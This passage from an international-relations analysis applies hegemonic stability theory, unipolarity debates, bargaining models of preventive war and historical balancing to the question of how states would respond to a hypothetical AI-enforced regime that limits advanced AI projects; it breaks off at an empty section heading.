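A leader in the dangerous middle range can try to soften the opposition. Fiammenghi considers three methods: hiding its ambitions, appealing to shared ideals, and paying potential rivals with money, protection or other benefits. The founders of an AI-enforced regime could appeal to the ideal of protecting humanity from dangerous machines, and governments that share this fear might accept a good deal of foreign control. Other governments would see the appeal as a cover for ambition, so the regime would still have to offer them benefits.

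The idea that a leader can win acceptance by providing benefits is part of hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order is most stable when one dominant power supplies and enforces it. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the theory its best-known example in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because the world economy had no leader. Britain could no longer stabilise it, and the United States was unwilling to. A leader would have kept its market open to goods that other countries could not sell, continued to lend abroad, and supplied cash in a banking panic. These services resemble public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. Every small country would rather let another pay, so Kindleberger concluded that one large country has to provide them.

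In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin examined how international orders led by a dominant state end. He argued that states try to change the international system when they expect to gain more than the attempt will cost. They obey a leader because it has shown that it can enforce its will, because they benefit from its order, and sometimes because they share its values. The order lasts while these reasons hold. Over time, the leader's costs rise, its technology spreads, and other states grow faster. In the past, a great war has usually decided who would lead next.

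Preventing an AI catastrophe would be a public good. If the regime stopped an AI system from escaping human control, Pakistan would be as safe from that system as the United States, even if it had signed nothing. Outsiders would therefore have reason to welcome the regime but not to obey it. A government that feared other countries' projects and trusted its own would want the regime to ban every project except its own.

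The regime could, however, withhold most of what the proposals offer outsiders, including access to the models in Forethought's proposal, a share of the profits and the supervised computing clusters in MIRI's proposal. Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), objected that the theory's supporters too readily assumed that a hegemon provides public goods. A state strong enough to run the system alone can also make others pay for it, and may charge them more than it is worth to them. Forethought's good-standing rule would leave outsiders open to this kind of exploitation, since the founders could change the requirements for good standing after everyone else had come to depend on it.

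John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) describes how a leading state can reassure weaker states that fear domination. After 1945 the United States joined institutions that gave weaker states a voice and made its own conduct easier to predict. It gave up some chances to exploit its power in return for an order that would still serve it when it was weaker. The United States accepted this bargain because it expected its lead to shrink and needed allies against the Soviet Union. A regime that expected its lead to grow without limit would have neither reason to restrain itself.

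Fiammenghi finds the same weakness in payments to rivals, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate or to take advantage of each other. Suppose a leader earns *c* each year while it pays its rivals and they refrain from balancing. If it stops paying, it earns a larger amount *t* for one year, and then *p* in every later year, when the rivals balance and it pays them nothing. With *d* as the weight that it puts on next year compared with this year, it keeps paying as long as

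*c* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *t* + *d* × *p* / (1 − *d*).

With illustrative values of *c* = 3, *t* = 5, *p* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the left side is 30 and the right side is 14, so the leader pays. Once the leader has crossed the absolute threshold, balancing can no longer hurt it and it saves the cost of the payments, so *p* might rise to 4. The right side is then 41, and the leader stops paying. The rivals can work this out in advance, and Fiammenghi expects them to defect once they do. The leader's promise to keep paying fails because the rivals will be unable to punish it for stopping.

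Before it crossed the threshold, a regime could try to solve this problem by giving outsiders something that would keep its value without the regime's goodwill. Shares in Forethought's project would not, because a shareholder without power depends on the majority to pay the dividends. Chips or a copy of the model would keep their value, but the regime exists to prevent others from having them. The regime would do better to offer ordinary assets that do not help to build AI, such as territorial settlements, energy plants, medicines or debt cancellation. These might satisfy many poorer countries, but they would do little to reassure a government whose main fear was that it would soon be defenceless.

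The regime could instead limit its own growth. Under MIRI's draft, the members stop training stronger systems, so their lead should not grow to the point where they no longer need anyone's consent. Outsiders could trust that limit as long as their inspectors could check it. But once the members stop, better algorithms might gradually erode their lead, as Gilpin would expect.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gives some reason to think that a regime could outlast its founders' advantage. Keohane argued that institutions help states see whether others are keeping the rules and save them from negotiating every question afresh. Since institutions are hard to build, states have reason to keep them after the dominant power that sponsored them declines. His examples came from trade, money and oil, where a state that catches another cheating can usually retaliate in kind and recover its losses.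 If a single hidden project could do irreversible harm, members could not rely on retaliation and would need the power to stop the project first. Keohane's argument therefore applies better to the regime's monitoring than to its enforcement.

### Why weak states might fight anyway

Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, accepted that a great-power war is impossible in a world with only one great power, but he disagreed with Wohlforth about the other states. He divided them into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the leader attacks them, and minor powers, which do not. Because his test was nuclear weapons, he counted North Korea as a major power and Japan as a minor one.

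Monteiro distinguishes three strategies a leading state might follow. Under defensive dominance, the state tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of them in its own favour. Under disengagement, it leaves other regions alone. MIRI's treaty, which freezes the ranking of states, would be defensive dominance, at least in AI. Forethought's project would be offensive dominance because it would change the ranking in its founders' favour. Monteiro expects both kinds of dominance to lead to wars with minor powers.

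He begins with the loss of allies. During the Cold War, a weak state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. A unipolar world has no second great power, and the major powers are poor substitutes because they are safe enough to avoid trouble and cannot send large forces far from home. Tariq Aziz, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, complained after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq no longer had a patron. In 1999 Serbia counted on Russia during NATO's bombing over Kosovo, but Russia ended up pressing it to accept NATO's terms.

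Weak states cannot know how the most powerful state will behave later, even if it is moderate now. Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that most of them will accommodate it. But its alliances favour some countries over their neighbours, and a neighbour with a grievance may see little worth preserving in the existing situation. Such states accept risks that look reckless to others. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although all three knew they were weaker.

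Monteiro calls the states that refuse to accommodate the leader "recalcitrant minor powers". With no protector, they try to defend themselves with better conventional defences, unconventional tactics and, if they can, nuclear weapons. The leader wants to stop them from getting nuclear weapons because a nuclear-armed opponent is nearly immune to its pressure, may set off a regional arms race, and may encourage others to balance. It therefore demands that the weak state give up its nuclear programme. The state may refuse, because fighting will probably bring defeat but giving in will certainly leave it exposed. The leader may then attack before the weapons are ready.

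Wars can also start when a recalcitrant state tests how much the leader will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait. However the war starts, the other recalcitrant states see what happens to a country that has not armed in time, which gives them more reason to arm. If the war ties down the leader's forces, they also have a better opportunity to do so. Monteiro thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq had this effect on Iran and North Korea. He adds that the United States spent a larger share of its time at war after 1989 than the great powers did in earlier periods.

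In reply, Wohlforth (2012) accepted that his theory had said too little about weak states and the leader's choice of strategy, and praised Monteiro for filling the gap. But he disputed that unipolarity was violent. He considered the period the most peaceful on record by nearly every other measure, including the number of people killed, and thought Monteiro's figures mostly reflected Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of the cost of those two wars came from fighting insurgents after the governments had fallen, which a theory about states does little to explain. He also doubted that weak states had lost much, since great powers were often unreliable protectors and their alliances sometimes made local wars worse.

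Monteiro developed the argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), and Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015) debated it with him in a published roundtable. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, pointed out that no country had started a nuclear weapons programme since 1991. All the recalcitrant states on Monteiro's list had begun theirs during the Cold War, mostly because they feared their neighbours. Beckley also thought that a unipole had less reason than a Cold War superpower to attack a weak state. When two superpowers compete, any small country may matter, but a leader without a rival can ignore most of them, which may reassure them.

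Beckley's point about programmes weakens Monteiro's claim that unipolarity itself makes states arm. His point about interest depends on the dominant power's indifference, so it is less comforting for the targets of an AI-enforced regime. The regime would have the dominance that Monteiro describes, but its founders would have adopted it because they believed that a dangerous system could come from almost anywhere, and MIRI's draft allows protective actions against any state, however small. A country that the United States could safely have ignored in 1995 would become important as soon as it hid a cluster of chips.

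Monteiro's mechanism would still work differently for AI. A weak state seeks nuclear weapons because a few of them, if they survive an attack, protect it permanently. An illegal AI model would offer no such protection unless it could do something extraordinary, such as defend the country's networks against the regime or help design other weapons. An AI-enforced regime that prevented the spread of illegal models might therefore lead some recalcitrant states to seek nuclear weapons, which are better understood.

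### On the way to a completed regime

Monteiro sets a limit on his theory that bears directly on AI. A unipole is the only great power, but other states keep enough freedom to make trouble. If it grew strong enough to control the external behaviour of every other state, he would call it a hegemon. States would then stand in a hierarchy instead of anarchy, and his theory would no longer apply. He says this might happen if, for example, the leader gained the ability to destroy every other country's nuclear weapons in a first strike. He considers that unlikely, and his theory does not address how a unipole might become a hegemon.

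A completed AI-enforced regime might pass this limit if its systems could find and disable nuclear forces as well as data centres. Outsiders would then have no way to defend themselves and no ally who could help, so Wohlforth's claim that resistance is futile would be close to true by definition. If the regime could only stop AI projects, outsiders could still resist it by other means, even if their AI work was hopeless. Russia could invade a neighbour, for example, and North Korea could test missiles.

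Nuclear-armed states have the strongest reason to resist before the regime reaches that point. Monteiro argued in the roundtable that such states can live with another country's overwhelming conventional strength because their arsenals guarantee their survival, and he explained China's restraint up to 2015 this way. But he added that the leader must accommodate rising powers' economic growth and respect the status quo in their regions. If it tries to hold back their growth, he expects them to balance. Beckley thought even this too optimistic, because China wanted to change the status quo in East Asia whatever the United States did, and its military budget had grown by 170 per cent in a decade.

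Case A would break Monteiro's condition immediately. If AI becomes the main source of economic growth, limiting the size of Chinese training runs would limit the Chinese economy. Case A would also threaten the guarantee of survival, because a project that aims at superintelligence might eventually find a way to disable missiles or track submarines. Wohlforth's and Monteiro's theories therefore give China little reason to submit while the project is under way. Balancing would not yet be futile, because China could still compete, but China would have reason to expect that it soon might be. Models of preventive war describe the bargaining that follows when one side's chances are about to disappear.

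Case B combines a large initial lead with a promise to stop growing. No outside coalition could easily match the United States and China, and nuclear-armed outsiders such as France and India would keep their deterrents for as long as the members kept to the freeze. They would probably tolerate the regime, at least if it left them room to prosper. But the freeze that makes the regime tolerable also prevents it from becoming a hegemon. It would have to enforce its rules for decades against weak states that it could punish but not fully control, and Monteiro expects repeated wars in that situation. The same applies to the few holdouts in case C, although they would have fewer chances to exploit a distraction because so many states would be enforcing the rules.

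Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how close the regime was to overwhelming power. Unlike a fleet of warships, the ability to break into a foreign data centre stays secret until someone uses it, and a demonstration would show the target which weakness to repair. The regime would benefit from claiming that resistance was already futile, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt the claim. Some might therefore give in while they could still resist successfully, and others might keep resisting after they had no chance of success.

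## Models of preventive war and secret armament

In case A, China's chance of resisting the regime would shrink over time, which would give it a motive to attack early. Both sides would also have a motive to bargain, since war would be ruinous and the regime would rather make concessions than fight. Mathematical models of bargaining explain why they might still fail to reach a deal. Related models cover states that have little hope of winning a war but could build AI in secret.

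### Why a deal should be possible

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments ever fight when both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting. He imagines two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each of them, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting is wasteful, and their range widens as fighting becomes more expensive.

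Governments can fail to reach a settlement within this range when they disagree about who would win a war and have no safe way to resolve the disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance. Russia therefore rejected Japan's proposed compromises. Japan could not correct the mistake by describing the quality of its army and its plan of attack, because the Russians would either have doubted the description or prepared for the attack. An excluded state that had found a way into the regime's data centres would have the same difficulty.

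Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that secrecy explains only some wars. By 1939 Britain had learned a good deal about Hitler's aims, and this made it more willing to fight. Powell also doubts that wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided, as first place in AI might seem to be. The rivals could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage. The problem is that the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

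### A promise that the regime could later break

Powell's point about the lottery applies to any settlement between an excluded state and a regime that is growing stronger. The regime has a commitment problem because it cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

Suppose that the two sides dispute something with a total value of 1, such as how much control the state keeps over its own AI industry, trade and defence. The state has a chance *p* of winning a war now and a smaller chance *q* from next year onwards. War costs it *c*, and it gives the future the weight *d* compared with the present. If it fights now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, the regime can at most let it have everything in dispute for this year, which is worth 1 − *d* of the total. From next year the regime needs to concede only what the state could then get by fighting, *q* − *c*, or nothing if that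 is negative. The state therefore attacks now if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *q* − *c*).

Fearon states the condition from the rising power's side. If that power's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, its rival attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². The weight on the future is δ, and *c* is a one-time cost of war, whereas the cost in the formula above is a share of everything in dispute.

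To illustrate the condition, suppose *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.05. Next year, fighting would cost the state more than it could expect to win, so the regime would not have to concede anything. Waiting is then worth at most 0.1, and the state attacks only if *p* is above 0.3. A nearly powerless state, with *p* at 0.05, submits. A state with *p* at 0.4 can expect 0.2 from war, so it may attack before its chances fall.

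A permanent share of 0.2 would be as good for that state as war. The regime would keep 0.8, compared with an expected 0.4 from war if fighting also reduced its payoff by 0.2. Both sides would therefore prefer any permanent share between 0.2 and 0.6 to war. But the regime could withdraw the share next year, when the state would be too weak to fight for it. The state can foresee this, so it attacks.

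This result holds even when the state judges the regime's intentions correctly. In Fearon's model the two sides understand each other perfectly, and neither expects an invasion. The weaker side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon thinks Austria and Germany faced something like this before 1914. Russia might sincerely have promised restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, it would have been drawn into a bolder policy that Austria would have had to tolerate. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

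Commitment problems can also explain why states arm or form alliances without fighting. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, argue from their own models that all balancing results from commitment problems, because a state that trusted a rising power's promises would have no reason to pay for arms. They define balancing as marshalling military resources, so their claim does not cover soft balancing. They also find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities troubles potential balancers more than uncertainty about its intentions, and that states are more likely to delay balancing than to leave it to others. An excluded state might delay too long because it would know very little about the regime's capabilities.

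### How quickly power shifts

Powell generalises Fearon's result. In his model, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus that peace saves. That surplus is the total in dispute minus the amounts the two sides could secure by fighting.

A slower decline can therefore prevent the war in the example even if the regime's promises are worthless. Suppose that the state's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.32 after one year, 0.23 after two and 0.05 after three. The regime can keep the peace one year at a time by letting the state have more than nine-tenths of what is in dispute in each of the first two years and about a third in the year after. This would be awkward for a regime meant to stop dangerous AI projects, because the state would be almost unrestricted in the first two years, when the regime most wanted to restrain it.

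Case B avoids much of this problem because the members freeze their own progress. If the excluded state's chance of winning slipped only from 0.4 to 0.35, waiting would be worth about 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 it could expect from war. But the terms for joining could also cause a sudden shift in power, because a state with large chip clusters would have to put them under supervision and would lose bargaining power as soon as it complied. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish leaders believed he would use them to press for more, so they refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

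An advantage for whoever attacks first can have the same effect. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight but would each like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful settlement is safe if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. When war costs each side 0.2, the gain has to exceed 0.4. If remote attacks cut the regime's cost to 0.01, a gain of just over 0.21 would be enough. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, credit Powell with showing that a first-strike advantage is equivalent to a rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of striking first, they also saw strong political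 reasons to wait. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disagreements harder to settle, because fewer settlements are safe.

### Making the promise more believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear that powerful AI will let it threaten their survival. They argue that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that leaders who mean well today may change their minds or lose office. Public promises offer weak protection because American voters might not punish a president who broke one to the country's advantage, and other states might no longer be able to. They would prefer "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries later, but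 they regard the most effective mechanisms as speculative.

Preventive war is less likely in these models when the adversary is uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use one against it. In the example, let *r* be the chance that the shift in power happens next year and the regime exploits it. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *r*) × 0.2, and a state with *p* at 0.4 attacks only if *r* is above about 0.44. If the state thinks each of the three conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the others hold, *r* is about 0.34 and it waits. At 80 per cent each, *r* is about 0.51 and it attacks. A modest improvement in the regime's credibility could therefore prevent a war even if the excluded state never fully trusted it.

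Fearon mentions an older remedy, the European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, reducing their motive to attack. An AI regime could compensate an outsider this way only with assets that would still give the outsider bargaining power later. In the example, the state would do as well by waiting as by going to war if the regime let it have everything in dispute for one year and assets worth about a ninth of the total from then on. The regime could hardly include chips or models among those assets.

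### When building in secret pays

A state that is too weak to attack can try to improve its later position with a covert programme. Let *t* be the chance that the regime detects the project in time, *G* the gain if the project succeeds, *L* the loss if the regime catches it, and *K* the cost of the work. The state builds in secret if

(1 − *t*)*G* − *tL* > *K*.

The table applies the formula to three illustrative cases in which *K* = 0.05.

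| Chance of detection, *t* | Gain, *G* | Loss if caught, *L* | (1 − *t*)*G* − *tL* | Does the state build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.13 | No |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |

With a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 0.2, the state stops building once the chance of detection passes about 0.64. In the last row, the state believes its survival depends on the project and it has nothing left to lose, so it builds even though it expects to fail nine times out of ten. The Soviet Union may have reasoned similarly when it built its first atomic bomb.

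The regime can make up for imperfect detection by threatening to withdraw benefits from states that cheat. At a detection rate of 0.5, the state in the first row would stop building if it stood to lose 0.4 instead of 0.2 when caught. This supports Forethought's good-standing terms, which would give compliant outsiders trade and model access that they could lose. It is also a reason not to cut difficult states off completely. At a detection rate of 0.9, the desperate state in the last row would abandon its project if it had only 0.06 to lose, but a regime that had already imposed every available penalty would have nothing left to threaten it with.

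The chance of detection also depends on how long the project takes. If the regime has a 30 per cent chance of finding a project each year, its overall chance is 51 per cent for a two-year project and about 66 per cent for a three-year one. With the values in the first row, the state would attempt the shorter project but not the longer one. Better algorithms would shorten projects, so the same surveillance that deterred a state when the regime began might not deter it five years later.

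The possibility of building in secret also affects whether a state attacks. The state in the earlier example, with *p* at 0.4, preferred war because it expected nothing from next year onwards. If it could count on a covert programme worth 0.1 after its cost, as in the first row, waiting would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, slightly less than the 0.2 it expects from war. At a detection rate of 0.4, the programme would be worth 0.17 after its cost, and the state would wait. At 0.9, the programme would be worth nothing, and the state would attack. Better surveillance therefore deters weak states from cheating but gives a strong state more reason to attack before the surveillance is in place.

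### Attacks on states that are not building anything

The secret-building formula treats detection and punishment as automatic, but the regime's members would have to decide whether to strike when the evidence was unclear. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make and a rival can try to stop. In their game, one state decides whether to invest in arms. Its rival receives an imperfect signal about that decision and can attack before the arms are ready.

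If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters any investment large enough to provoke one, and peace holds. If the investment may escape notice, the state is tempted to confront its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, so it may attack without proof. War is therefore most likely when a hidden programme would greatly change the balance of power and the evidence about it is ambiguous. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

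A simplified version shows how detection matters. Suppose the regime thinks it equally likely that a state is or is not hiding a project, searches for one and finds nothing. If the search would have found a real project half the time, the chance that the state is hiding one is now one in three. If it would have found one nine times out of ten, the chance is one in eleven. A regime willing to strike when the chance is at least 20 per cent would attack after the weaker search but not the stronger one.

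Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive attacks are more likely to hit states that are not arming, because states respond to the threat. If a regime is willing to strike at a 20 per cent chance of guilt, states will hide projects only often enough to keep the chance near that level, so about four in five of the regime's strikes without proof will hit innocent states. If striking takes so little effort and risk that a 5 per cent chance is enough, about nineteen in twenty will. Remote shutdown could involve very little of either for the regime. Mistaken shutdowns would each do less harm than a mistaken invasion, but there might be many more of them.

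Punishing innocent states by mistake would also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to gain from obeying. If *G* = 0.5, *L* = 0.2 and *K* = 0.05 as before, and the regime detects 70 per cent of projects, the state does not build when innocent states are never punished, but building becomes worthwhile when they are punished 30 per cent of the time. The regime would therefore benefit from letting suspected states prove their innocence, for example through inspections by a neutral party, and from publishing what it would accept as proof.

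Debs and Monteiro argue in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it faces a serious threat without a reliable ally and can deter a preventive attack with its own conventional forces or an ally's protection. Weak, unprotected states may want the bomb but cannot get it. By analogy, China could build AI openly because its army and missiles would deter an attack, while a small state would have to hide its project or give up. The comparison is imperfect because an AI project could be much easier to hide than a uranium plant, and a state could copy a finished model to many places before anyone destroyed the original.

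Powell describes another cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state that must pay indefinitely for the forces that deter its rival may find it cheaper to fight once and remove the threat. An AI regime would have to pay for surveillance for as long as its restrictions lasted, so its members might try to overthrow a hostile outsider's government rather than keep monitoring it. MIRI's draft formally forbids regime change.

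### How far the assumptions hold

The attack formula assumes that the regime dictates the terms once it is stronger. In Powell's model, the declining state makes the offers, so it can demand as much as its rival would concede to avoid a war. If war would cost the regime 0.2, the excluded state in the example could hold out for 0.25 after the shift, and it would attack now only if *p* were above about 0.53. If remote enforcement cut the regime's cost to 0.01, the state could hold out for only 0.06 and would attack if *p* were above about 0.35. Lowering the regime's cost of war thus removes much of an outsider's protection even when the outsider makes the offers.

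The formula also assumes that war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. An excluded state that bombed the regime's data centres might delay it by only a year or two and would then face the same problem with an angrier opponent. So *p* should be the chance of ending the threat permanently, which for most states is much lower than the chance of a successful raid.

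Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker. He acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, and such a leader might attack even when waiting would be better under the formula. Powell adds that factions within a country can cause a war that a united country would avoid, because they cannot trust one another to keep to a division of power at home. Limits on AI might hurt an excluded state's army or a large technology company far more than the country as a whole. Either might even run a covert project without telling the government, and threatening the government would then do little to deter it.

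Governments would also have only a vague idea of the odds. Fearon argues that two rational states with the same information should agree on who would win, but he allows that real leaders may reach different answers because the question is so complicated. He knew of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its own chances because its opponent stood firm. Estimates of *q* would be especially poor for AI, because they depend on systems that nobody has built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of preventive war, but that they might take much greater risks if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops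 superintelligence.

The most important omission is a nuclear deterrent that would survive an attack. If a nuclear-armed excluded state went to war with nuclear-armed members, the damage could exceed the value of everything in dispute, in which case even certain victory would not justify attacking. The deterrent would also protect part of what the state has after the regime pulled ahead, so the state would lose less by waiting than the formula assumes. If its missiles protected even an eighth of what was in dispute, the state with a *p* of 0.4 would prefer to wait.

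Fearon doubts that AI would remove this protection. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even advanced AI could not promise a reliable disarming strike, because nobody could test one realistically and the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers cut off from outside networks. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that the truth may matter less than what leaders believe. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might attack even if the fear was unfounded.

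An excluded state might also think it could sabotage the regime's data centres without starting a nuclear war. If that reduced the cost of attacking to 0.05 and left the other values unchanged, the state would attack whenever its chance of success was above 0.15 instead of 0.3. However, sabotage is less likely than war to end the threat for good. The regime could make the same calculation about the excluded state's data centres.

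## Alliances and wars under past leading powers

Formal models can identify when an excluded state would gain by resisting, but finding out how often states in a similar position have resisted requires historical evidence. Until about twenty years ago, most of that evidence came from Europe. The Habsburgs, France and Germany each came close to dominating the continent before losing to a coalition. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), the political scientist Christopher Layne described the lesson many scholars drew as a "seemingly ironclad rule" that other great powers always balance against hegemons and defeat them. The rule fits Europe's land powers fairly well, but it fits leading sea powers and most of the world outside Europe much less well.

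### Five centuries of alliances

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, tested the rule on great-power alliances over the past five centuries. They treated Europe and the wider maritime world as separate systems. In Europe the leading power was the state with the dominant army, and in the maritime system it was the state with the dominant navy. The leading naval power was usually also the richest state: the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today. They asked how often other great powers formed alliances against the leader, how large those alliances were, and how often great powers allied with the leader instead.

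Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe, but Levy and Thompson (2007) found in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, not against weaker leaders. This matches the middle of Fiammenghi's security curve, where a state is strong enough to alarm the others but not to defeat them all.

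The pattern reversed at sea, where coalitions against the leader were much less common and became rarer and smaller as power grew more concentrated. Alliances with the leading sea power became more frequent and larger than alliances against it.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. States care most about their territory and their constitution. A large army can seize land, depose a government and impose a new social order. Sea powers have smaller armies and usually want access to markets, which does not require them to govern other great powers. Trading partners may resent a sea power's terms, but they fear invasion far more. Great powers also have reasons to join the leading sea power. It can support them against a dangerous neighbour, give them a place in a profitable trading system, or let them share the spoils of a war it seems likely to win. On this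 account, nobody should have expected a coalition against the United States after the Cold War.

Wohlforth's argument could also explain this result, since he would expect coalitions to become rarer as a leader grew stronger and opposing it became hopeless. If states tolerated sea powers because they were harmless, an AI-enforced regime would also have to be harmless to avoid opposition, but if states gave in to superior strength, a strong enough regime could avoid opposition however it behaved.

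The timing of the leaders' strength may also exaggerate the pattern. Britain in 1815 and the United States in 1945 had just won great wars at the head of large coalitions, so their lead was greatest when they had many allies and their rivals had been defeated. The sample is small, because only a handful of states led at sea over the five centuries. Several decades of British dominance are closer to one observation than to many.

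### Resistance without allies

In a published exchange with Levy and Thompson, *Sea Powers, Continental Powers, and Balancing Theory* (2011), David Blagden objected that they had left out internal and asymmetric balancing. A state balances asymmetrically when it looks for a cheap way to offset the leader's strength instead of matching it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, some French naval officers wanted torpedo boats and fast cruisers that could raid British trade, since France could not afford to match Britain's battle fleet. Germany took the more expensive course of building battleships. Neither policy required an ally, so a count of alliances would include neither.

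Levy and Thompson stood by their result about coalitions. Alliances are also easier to interpret than new weapons, because a treaty lists its members and often makes clear whom they fear. A new warship may be meant for several possible enemies, or built mainly to support the shipyard.

Blagden's objection still matters a great deal for AI, because an excluded state would be more likely to build chip factories, hide a computing cluster or prepare cyberattacks than to sign a mutual defence treaty. The maritime record is therefore decent evidence that outsiders would struggle to unite against a distant leader, but much weaker evidence that they would submit to it.

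### Systems outside Europe

Waltz and many other realists treated balancing as a tendency of all international systems. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested that claim with eight studies of systems that most specialists in international relations had ignored. The studies cover the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before unification, the pre-Columbian Americas, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

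The editors counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check a potential hegemon of the whole system. They classed allying with that hegemon against a local rival as bandwagoning. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and called a system hierarchical if one state dominated most of it by political and military means.

By these standards, hegemony formed "over and over again" in their cases. In a summary of the project, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Kaufman, Little and others went further, concluding that lasting hegemonies routinely form and that balancing does little to explain the cases in which none did. Levy (2022), in *Research Summary*, agrees that hegemonies emerged in other self-contained continental systems, but says he and Thompson are still trying to explain why Europe differed.

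China shows how a coalition can fail even when everyone sees the danger. In the fourth century BC, reforms let Qin tax and conscript its people more effectively than its rivals could. Statesmen in the other six major states argued for decades over whether to combine against Qin or make terms with it. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, stresses how well Qin exploited these divisions by offering separate deals and bribing officials. Qi, the state furthest from Qin, stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five between 230 and 222 BC. Qi surrendered the next year almost without a battle.

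States also misjudged which power was the greatest danger. Around 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was closer and seemed more aggressive. Rome defeated Philip and within about fifty years controlled Greece. The smaller states had balanced against a threat, as Walt would predict, but helped a stronger state dominate them all. Kaufman and colleagues think such mistakes are likely whenever several states might become hegemons, since opposing one may strengthen another. An outsider in case A could make the same mistake by helping China defeat the American-led project, or by helping the founders contain China.

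A coalition of Assyria's neighbours fought the Assyrian army to a standstill at Qarqar in 853 BC, but its members later went back to quarrelling with each other. When Damascus and Israel attacked Judah in the 730s BC, Judah's king, Ahaz, paid Assyria to intervene. Assyria destroyed both attackers and made Judah a tributary.

In East Asia, weaker states accepted a dominant power for long periods. Korea and Vietnam paid tribute to Ming China and acknowledged its higher rank. David Kang attributes the region's stability to China's strength, trade and a shared culture in which that rank seemed proper. But when the Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407, the Vietnamese fought for two decades until the Chinese left, and then resumed paying tribute. They accepted a lower rank as long as they could govern themselves, which suggests that outsiders might tolerate an AI regime's restrictions more easily than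 its inspectors.

Some conditions that helped leaders win in these systems would also help an AI-enforced regime. Kaufman and colleagues found that empires grew when rulers discovered better ways to govern distant provinces and send messages across them. AI could make both much easier. Weaker states used to catch up by copying the leader's methods, although nobles and officials who stood to lose from reform often obstructed this. A regime that bans advanced AI projects tries to prevent such copying. The European balance also survived partly because powerful newcomers, above all Russia and the United States, entered the system from its edges. A worldwide regime would leave no outside power to enter the system and oppose it.

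Other conditions would make a regime's position harder. Ancient conquerors could draw taxes and soldiers from captured land, which helped them fight the next war, but a regime would gain neither by disabling a foreign data centre. Modern nationalism makes foreign control more difficult to maintain, and some states now have nuclear weapons, which no ancient state had. The studies also provide no evidence about whether voting rules or shared control would reassure outsiders, since the editors found no important international organisations in the ancient world.

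### How often leading powers went to war

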